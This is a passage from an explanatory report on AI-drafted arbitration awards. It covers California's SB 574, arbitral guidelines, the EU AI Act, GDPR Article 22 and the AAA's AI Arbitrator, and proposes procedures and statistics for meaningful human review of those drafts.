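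LaPaglia's argument resembled the one that succeeded in Quebec. His contract promised a neutral arbitrator, a written decision and a statement of reasons, so he argued that an arbitrator who used AI in place of his own judgment had exceeded his powers. A future American court could accept this argument. But law professor David Horton said in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough.

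### California's new statute

California has since enacted SB 574, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. According to the official summary reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an arbitrator may not delegate any part of the decision-making process to generative AI, or rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first making appropriate disclosures to the parties. The disclosure rule would have applied to the Roblox remark if AI supplied it. Most California statutes take effect on January 1 of the following year, so SB 574 will probably take effect in January 2027.

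The statute's effect on AI-drafted awards is uncertain and depends largely on whether proposing a result counts as "any part" of the process. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) said that an early version of the bill would have kept the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator out of California-based cases. The association could argue that its human arbitrators make the decision and use the draft only as a starting point.

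The ban covers only "generative" AI. Elsewhere, the statute defines this as a system that can produce synthetic content such as text or images. If the same definition applies to arbitrators, a classifier that returns only a probability of winning, such as 60%, may fall outside the ban, although that number could influence an arbitrator as much as a written draft. Before the bill passed, Horton also warned that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

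### Guidance from arbitral bodies

Arbitral bodies agree that a person must decide, but they differ on how much AI may do. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in the UK, has one of the stricter guidelines. As Arbitration Matters' *Québec* quotes it, arbitrators should avoid giving AI tools tasks such as legal analysis, interpreting the facts or applying the law to them, if this could influence a decision. This seems to rule out most AI-drafted awards, because drafting an award involves all of these tasks and the draft could influence the arbitrator, who reads it before deciding.

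The American Arbitration Association lets AI do the analysis but requires a person to take responsibility for it. Its guidance calls for independent human judgment, checks against trusted sources and disclosure of AI tools to the parties, according to Bloomberg Government. Both sides must agree before the association uses its AI Arbitrator.

Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) surveyed other arbitration bodies in February 2026. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's guidance also rules out delegating decisions to AI and encourages arbitrators to manage AI issues actively. Vienna's arbitration center recommends that parties investigate a tool before using it and disclaims liability for how parties and arbitrators use AI. The International Chamber of Commerce had set up a task force but had not yet published its results. The centers in London, Singapore, Hong Kong and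 Dubai had no dedicated AI guidelines.

Such guidance is usually voluntary, but parties can make it binding. Ciarb's guideline includes a template agreement on how much AI the parties will allow and a template order for the arbitrator. If the parties adopt one and the arbitrator ignores it, the loser can argue that the arbitrator broke the agreed procedure, an argument that succeeded in Quebec.

Disclosure tells the parties what the arbitrator is using and gives them a chance to object before the award. It can also protect the award, because under many arbitration laws a party who knows of a problem and stays silent may lose the right to complain later. Consent, unlike disclosure, can change what the arbitrator is allowed to do. Arbitration Matters suggests that if the parties agree to let AI decide all or part of their dispute, they will have very little room to challenge the award on that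 ground.

It is less clear whether parties can consent to a process with no human involved. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act enforces arbitration agreements according to their terms, but that an award no human had signed might not be enforceable. Consent also means little if it is part of a store's standard terms and the buyer cannot realistically refuse. A useful consent form would name the system, list its tasks and specify what the human will check.

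### Neutral suggestions and private tools

A mediator who shows the owner and the contractor a program's figure of $60,000 isn't delegating a decision, because either side can refuse the figure. But they may give it more weight than an opponent's offer because it comes from a neutral person. The mediator should therefore tell them that a program produced the figure, what kind of cases the program learned from and who paid for it. The mediator should also get a side's permission before putting its confidential documents into the program.

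A lawyer who uses a forecast in private owes duties mainly to the client. Under SB 574, California lawyers who use generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output and keep confidential information out of systems that unauthorized people can access. They must also disclose the use of generative AI in documents they submit to a court. The duties the statute lists for lawyers don't include telling the opponent about a forecast used in negotiation.

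### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The list in Annex III includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, and systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. According to the act's introductory text, a dispute resolution body's system should count as high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, and a human must make a court's final decision.

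An award has legal effects, so a system that drafts one is probably high-risk. A program that only sorts documents probably isn't, because the act exempts many narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. A mediator's forecasting tool is harder to classify, because its suggestion has no legal effect but the settlement that follows is a binding contract. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and these may make the boundary clearer.

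| Use of AI | Who must decide | Who should know about it | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a binding award | The arbitrator, unless the parties agree otherwise and the law allows it | Both parties, before the arbitrator uses it | Probably |
| Neutral suggestion | The parties | Both parties, when they see the figure | Unclear |
| One party's private forecast | That party | The client | Probably not |

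Article 14, on human oversight, applies mainly to the company that builds a high-risk system. The company must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. Under a separate article, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

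These rules make a real review possible but don't guarantee one. A developer could provide every control that Article 14 requires, and the arbitrator could still sign each draft after two minutes. A breach of the act doesn't automatically annul an award, because annulment depends on arbitration law.

The duties for Annex III systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will now start on December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The act can also cover developers outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

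### When a settlement offer is an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Its Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It protects individuals, so it wouldn't apply if the warehouse owner were a company, but it could if the claimant were someone hurt in a car accident.

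Article 22 probably applies if an insurer's program rejects a person's claim and no employee looks at it, because the rejection denies the person money they may depend on. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies to an automated opening offer of $46,000. The claimant can refuse the offer and go to a hearing with the same rights as before, which suggests that the offer alone doesn't decide the claim. The argument for applying Article 22 is stronger if the insurer treats the program's figure as final, or if the claimant can't afford to wait for a hearing.

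An offer may still fall under the rule even if an employee presses "send". European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture isn't enough. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same logic, a vendor's estimate of the lowest sum a claimant would accept could count as a decision if the insurer's staff almost always follow it.

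If Article 22 does apply, the insurer can automate the decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the claimant, a law authorizes it, or the claimant has explicitly consented. The contract justification is hard for the contractor's insurer to use, because the person claiming against the contractor isn't its customer. An insurer that relies on a contract or on consent must let the claimant give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Injury claims face tighter limits because they involve health data, which an insurer can use in such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so insurers should check the wording in force.

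## Designing human review that can change the outcome

The law can require a person with real authority over the result, but it leaves open what that person should do with a machine's draft. The American Arbitration Association had to decide this for its AI Arbitrator, and it has published enough about the system to show which mistakes the review is likely to catch and which it could miss.

### From submission to signed award

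The American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. It trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert input, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). National Law Review reported that the limit in mid-2026 was $25,000 per claim, so the $100,000 roof dispute would have been too large. The association has since extended the system to commercial cases. Its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, doesn't state which commercial awards, if any, the system learned from.

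That page and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) describe these steps:

1. The claimant files the claim and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. The claimant submits arguments and evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. Each has ten business days.
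3. The AI summarizes the submissions, and the parties check and comment on the summaries.
4. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster.
5. The AI lists the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, then analyzes them. The arbitrator comments on the analysis.
6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, then signs it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

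Parties who choose this process consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". The 2025 version of the rules had the human arbitrator "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision, and the 2026 version added "revising as needed". Arbitrators could rewrite any part of a draft under both versions, so the new words gave them no extra power, but they do make the arbitrator's role clearer to the parties.

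In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association describes the parties as the first level of human oversight. They can catch some mistakes. If a summary of the roof dispute left out the clause that makes the owner responsible for the drains, the contractor could point this out. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so if the summary included the clause but the AI misread it in its analysis, only the arbitrator could notice.

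### What the published figures leave out

The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35–45% and delivers a result 20–25% sooner. It gave nearly the same figures in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* in October 2025, before the service opened, and attributed them to early testing. The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* reports that the system had one case on its docket in February 2026. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no award as of March, partly because both sides must consent. On its product page, the association now attributes the savings to "early results" in construction disputes, but it also advertises them for commercial cases.

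The reported time savings are also inconsistent. The association told Bloomberg Government that a case could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a 40–50% reduction and about twice the advertised one. If both sides used all their time under the rules, the steps would take at least 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus time for comments on the summaries. A case could take 30–45 days only if the parties finished early or the count started later.

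The product page, the rules and the latest release notes leave out more important figures: the number of cases decided, the share of drafts that arbitrators changed, the share of awards that were wrong, and the time arbitrators spent on each draft. Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* notes that parties would want to know whether human reviewers confirmed or overturned the drafts. Without these figures, nobody outside the association can tell whether the review works.

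Arbitrators who tested the system reported that they went through case materials 30–50% faster and remained confident in the outcomes, according to Xira. Their confidence doesn't show that they were right. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* suggests that users track case length, fees, later challenges and the quality of awards. Challenges will reveal few mistakes, since American courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

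The most useful public evidence about the review is the list of software faults in the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes*. An update in July 2026 fixed one fault that let arbitrators move on to the award amounts before giving the required feedback on the key issues, and another that let the system use its analysis of an issue before that analysis was complete. Four known problems remained. One only sent duplicate emails, but the other three could keep information from the arbitrator. The analysis of key issues or the case summary might not appear, and a page could wrongly show that the claimant had not submitted a position statement. The notes don't state whether any of these faults affected a real award.

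### A procedure for reviewing a draft

The procedure below keeps most of the association's steps and adds checks where a mistake could go unnoticed. Nobody has tested it as a whole, so a service should try it on closed cases first.

| Stage | What the arbitrator sees | What the arbitrator records |
|---|---|---|
| Check the file | A list of documents that both parties have confirmed | Anything missing or unreadable |
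| Read | The contract, both sides' statements and the main evidence | The issues, in the arbitrator's own words |
| Take a provisional view | The same documents, with no AI analysis | The likely winner on each issue, the amount and any doubts |
| Compare | The AI's analysis and draft award | Each difference, and the document that resolves it |
| Decide | Everything, including the parties' comments | Final reasons, including why the loser's best argument failed |

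The reviewer should be an arbitrator who knows the type of dispute, has no stake in the result and has seen examples of the system's past mistakes. A building expert without legal training might miss the effect of the drainage clause, and a lawyer who has never handled a building case might miss a false claim about the roof. The association trains its arbitrators to review AI analysis.

Checking that the file is complete comes first because careful reading can't make up for a missing document. An arbitrator who is wrongly notified that the claimant filed no statement may decide the case without it. Comparing the file with a list of documents that both parties have confirmed would reveal the error in a minute or two.

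The AI's analysis should stay hidden until the arbitrator has written a provisional view. In the roof dispute, the arbitrator reads the contract and notes the question of who had to clear the drain. When the AI's draft then appears without mentioning drains, the omission is obvious. An arbitrator who read the draft first could more easily miss it. A drawback is that people may cling to their first answer, as laboratory work on deciding first suggests. The arbitrator should therefore have to explain every difference between the draft and the provisional view, whichever one the final award follows.

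The association's own process has a different advantage. Its arbitrators edit the list of issues before the AI writes the draft, so adding the drainage clause at that point could change the whole award. A service could keep this advantage by letting the arbitrator submit the issues from the provisional view for the AI to analyze.

Every binding award needs all five stages, because the parties agreed to a decision by an arbitrator. A service that only proposes settlements can be more selective. It could start with the draft in routine cases and save full review for those where:

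- the claim is large, or one side has no lawyer;
- repeated runs of the system name different winners;
- a party has objected to a summary;
- the law or the type of contract is new to the system;
- a random draw selects the case.

The random cases show how often the system errs in disputes that look routine.

### Keeping a record of the review

For each disputed issue, the arbitrator should record which page decided it and explain why in a sentence or two. A signature and a tick beside "I have reviewed this draft" are not enough. The arbitrator should do this even when accepting the draft unchanged, because if only changes required an explanation, a tired reviewer could save work by making none.

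The platform can also store the provisional view, the draft, the final award, the model's version and the time the arbitrator opened each document. These times are weak evidence of review because a document can be open on screen without being read, but an arbitrator who never opened the contract did not check its drainage clause.

Such a record would help people detect too much reliance on AI. After the Quebec court annulled an AI-drafted award, Law360 asked how anyone could detect this when an award has no obvious errors such as invented cases. The association's rules make it harder, because the parties promise not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses, and the association can withhold documents it considers privileged or confidential.

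Publishing the full record would expose the arbitrator's private deliberations. A reasonable compromise is for the institution to keep the record sealed and give the parties a certificate that lists the completed stages and their times. A court or an independent auditor could then ask for the full record. The parties need to agree to this before the case begins, when neither knows who will benefit.

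### How parties can object or leave

A party in an AI Arbitrator case can object to the human arbitrator for reasons such as bias or a lack of diligence. Under the rules, the association then removes that person, and the AI selects another. The parties can also agree at the start that the award will only be advisory, or pause the case for up to 30 days to try mediation. After the award, the arbitrator can correct clerical, typographical and calculation errors but can't reconsider the decision.

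Once both parties have agreed to the process, neither can leave on its own. The case moves elsewhere only if both parties want this, more than two parties are involved, or the association decides the case doesn't fit the platform. Some limit makes sense because a respondent who expects to lose could otherwise leave to cause delay. But the parties don't know the proposed outcome when they comment on the summaries, so a right to leave at that stage would be hard to abuse. Whoever leaves could pay the wasted $2,500.

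Parties also need a way to object to the analysis. Showing them the full draft would let the contractor point out that it missed the drainage clause. But it would also invite the losing side to argue the whole case again, and might make the arbitrator look committed to a result too early. A less risky option is to show the parties the issues and the evidence linked to each, without the proposed answers, and give them three business days to submit corrections. The arbitrator would have to respond to each correction in the award.

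Human review should happen before the arbitrator signs, since arbitration law often limits changes afterwards. Wolters Kluwer proposes that the case record identify the model and its version, and that parties be able to challenge a model with a known leaning. Parties would need published test results that measure a model's leaning to make much use of that right.

### Why a low override rate proves little

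If 16 of 200 draft awards name the wrong winner, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors corrects about 10 and misses about 6. A reviewer who catches 25% corrects 4 and misses 12. The table shows two other possibilities.

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts corrected | Sound drafts spoiled | Override rate | Wrong awards issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% | 16 | about 10 | 0 | 5% | about 6 |
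| Catches 25% | 16 | 4 | 0 | 2% | 12 |
| Catches 25% but spoils six sound drafts | 16 | 4 | 6 | 5% | 18 |
| Catches every error from a better system | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2% | 0 |

An override rate of 2% could therefore mean 12 wrong awards or none. The rate could be that low at one service because the drafts are excellent and at another because nobody reads them. A higher rate is no more informative, since 5% could mean six wrong awards or 18.

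The override rate is even less useful for judging one arbitrator. If 8% of drafts contain errors, a reviewer who catches 60% of those errors has about a 9% chance of overriding none of 50 drafts. Most arbitrators will handle far fewer than 50, so a record with no overrides will be common among both careful and careless reviewers.

Overrides are still worth publishing, but grouped by whether the arbitrator changed the winner, the amount or only the reasons. A service where arbitrators rewrite the reasons in a third of the drafts but never change a winner has a different problem from one where they change nothing.

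### Testing reviewers with flawed drafts

The simplest way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant known errors in the drafts they review. A test coordinator takes closed cases with well-established answers, puts one serious error in each draft award and mixes the drafts into the reviewers' normal work. If a reviewer approves one, the platform stops it before it leaves the service, and the coordinator withdraws it.

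Using closed cases for these tests protects real parties. If a test used a live case, the arbitrator would see a wrong answer and might stay influenced by it, so another arbitrator would have to take over, with only five business days to finish. Reviewers should know that the service runs these tests, but not which drafts are tests.

Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 56% to 81%. At those rates, reviewers would miss between three and seven of the 16 wrong drafts in the earlier example. If the service requires a catch rate of at least 60%, this result isn't enough to show that reviewers meet it, because the interval extends below 60%. They would have needed to catch 37 of the 50. A larger test with the same catch rate, 140 out of 200, would narrow the interval to about 63% to 76%.

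The choice of errors affects the result as much as the number. Suppose 20 of the 50 drafts contain visible mistakes, such as an invented case or a sum that doesn't add up, and reviewers catch 19. The other 30 leave out a decisive clause or document, and reviewers catch 16. The overall catch rate is 70%, but it is 95% for visible mistakes and only 53% for omissions. If the real system rarely invents cases but often misses clauses, the 70% overstates how many of its errors reviewers would catch. The coordinator should copy errors that the system has made before and report the results by type.

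The test also needs to include sound drafts, or reviewers could score 100% by rejecting everything. If they wrongly change the winner in four of 50 sound drafts, their error rate on sound drafts is 8%. At that rate, they would introduce about 15 errors into the 184 sound drafts in the earlier example while correcting about 11 in the other drafts, so the review would do more harm than good. That conclusion would be uncertain, because with only 50 sound drafts in the test, the true rate could be as low as 3%.

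The results describe the reviewers as a group. The association's product page lists 17 arbitrators on its panel, so 50 planted errors would give each about three. Someone who missed two of three might be careless or unlucky. The service should use the results to decide on training and workload, and repeat the test before taking action against an individual.

Test drafts must also stay out of the system's training data. Xira reports that the arbitrators' edits feed back into the AI Arbitrator to improve it. If the system treats approved drafts as correct, it learns to repeat the errors that reviewers miss.

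### Independent second review

Planted errors show whether reviewers notice known problems. Finding unknown ones requires a second arbitrator who decides some of the same cases without seeing the AI's draft or the first arbitrator's award. The second arbitrator should start from the parties' original uploads, because two people who work from the same incomplete file will probably make the same mistake.

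A small sample of awards can easily miss the errors. If six of 200 awards are wrong, a random sample of 30 will contain none of them about 37% of the time. If 12 are wrong, it will contain none about 13% of the time. People doing honest work also often disagree, so a reviewer's different answer doesn't prove the first one was wrong.

The sample is more useful for measuring how strongly the draft influences the person who signs. Suppose arbitrators who haven't seen the AI's draft reach the same result as the AI in 80% of cases, while those who have seen it do so in 98%. The gap suggests that the draft is changing decisions. The change could be an improvement if the draft cites evidence that people overlook, so an expert should read the files where the two groups differ.

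If a second person reviews the case before the award, the appointed arbitrator should consider that person's reasons but still make the decision. Otherwise the parties would get a ruling from someone they never accepted.

### Workload, pay and the power to stop the system

A reviewer with too little time will sign whatever looks sensible. If a full review takes three hours, 15 drafts due in the same week take 45 hours, which is more than a normal working week even for someone with no other cases. A service should time the review in a trial, use the result to cap the number of drafts per arbitrator, and keep spare arbitrators for busy weeks. Under the association's rules, only unusual and exceptional circumstances justify issuing an award after the deadline. A backlog should count as such a circumstance, or arbitrators will shorten their reviews to meet the deadline.

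Pay can have the same effect. An arbitrator paid a flat $900 per case earns $900 an hour by signing after one hour, but only $300 an hour by reading for three. The association's $2,500 charge covers its own fees and the arbitrator's pay, but the rules don't specify how the association calculates that pay. Paying by the hour, up to a limit that allows a full review, would remove the reward for speed. It might encourage slow work, but the stored times would help reveal that.

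Because the AI selects arbitrators, those who often rewrite its drafts may worry about getting fewer cases, even if the system ignores their record. Choosing at random among qualified arbitrators without conflicts of interest would remove that worry. The service should also keep override rates out of decisions about pay and appointments, since any target would encourage arbitrators to change drafts, or leave them alone, just to meet it.

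An arbitrator can correct one award but can't fix a fault that affects every case. Reviewers therefore need someone to report to who can stop the system without asking the sales team. The association has an AI Governance Committee that oversees compliance, ethics and the model's output, but its published answers to common questions don't state whether the committee can suspend the service. A workable rule would suspend drafting for a type of dispute when:

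- a fault hides a party's documents or lets an arbitrator skip a required stage;
- two reviewers report the same serious error within a month;
- reviewers fail a flawed-draft test;
- the vendor changes the model before the service has tested it;
- monitoring shows that new cases have moved too far from past ones.

Arbitrators can decide the pending cases without drafts in the meantime. Before restarting, the service should repair the fault, repeat the relevant tests and list every award that arbitrators signed under the faulty version. Under the association's present rules, an arbitrator can't reopen those awards to correct a wrong decision. The parties would have to agree to a new award or go to court, so they need prompt notice before the court's deadline passes.

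### Does full review cost too much?

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* raises the question of how arbitrators can check the system's output and still save time. They can do so partly because most of the nine weeks goes to the parties' submissions. Two more hours of reading would fit within the five business days the arbitrator already has.

The cost of full review is harder to judge. If the association's $2,500 charge already reflects its claimed 35–45% saving, an ordinary case would cost about $3,850 to $4,550, a saving of $1,350 to $2,050. Two extra hours of review, at an assumed $300 an hour, would add $600. The parties would still save about 19–32%, more than half of the claimed saving.

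The amount at stake determines whether those hours are worth paying for. In the example of the 200 drafts, suppose a quick review that starts with the draft catches 25% of the errors and a full review catches 60%. Suppose also that the service can identify the riskier half of the cases, which contains 12 of the 16 errors.

| Review | Extra cost | Wrong outcomes that get through | Extra cost per error prevented |
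|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review of every case | $0 | 12.0 | |
| Full review of the riskier half | $60,000 | 7.8 | about $14,300 |
| Full review of every case | $120,000 | 6.4 | about $21,400 |

Extending full review from the riskier half of cases to all of them costs another $60,000 and prevents only 1.4 more errors, or about $43,000 per error prevented. That is more than a wrong decision could transfer between the parties in a claim under $25,000, but it is well worth paying in disputes the size of the roof claim.

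A service that proposes settlements can use this calculation to give small, routine cases a quick review. An arbitrator can't, because each party to a binding award is entitled to a decision in its own case, however small the claim. If the fee doesn't cover the time needed to read the case, the service can raise the fee or offer only advisory awards, so that either side can reject a mistaken one.
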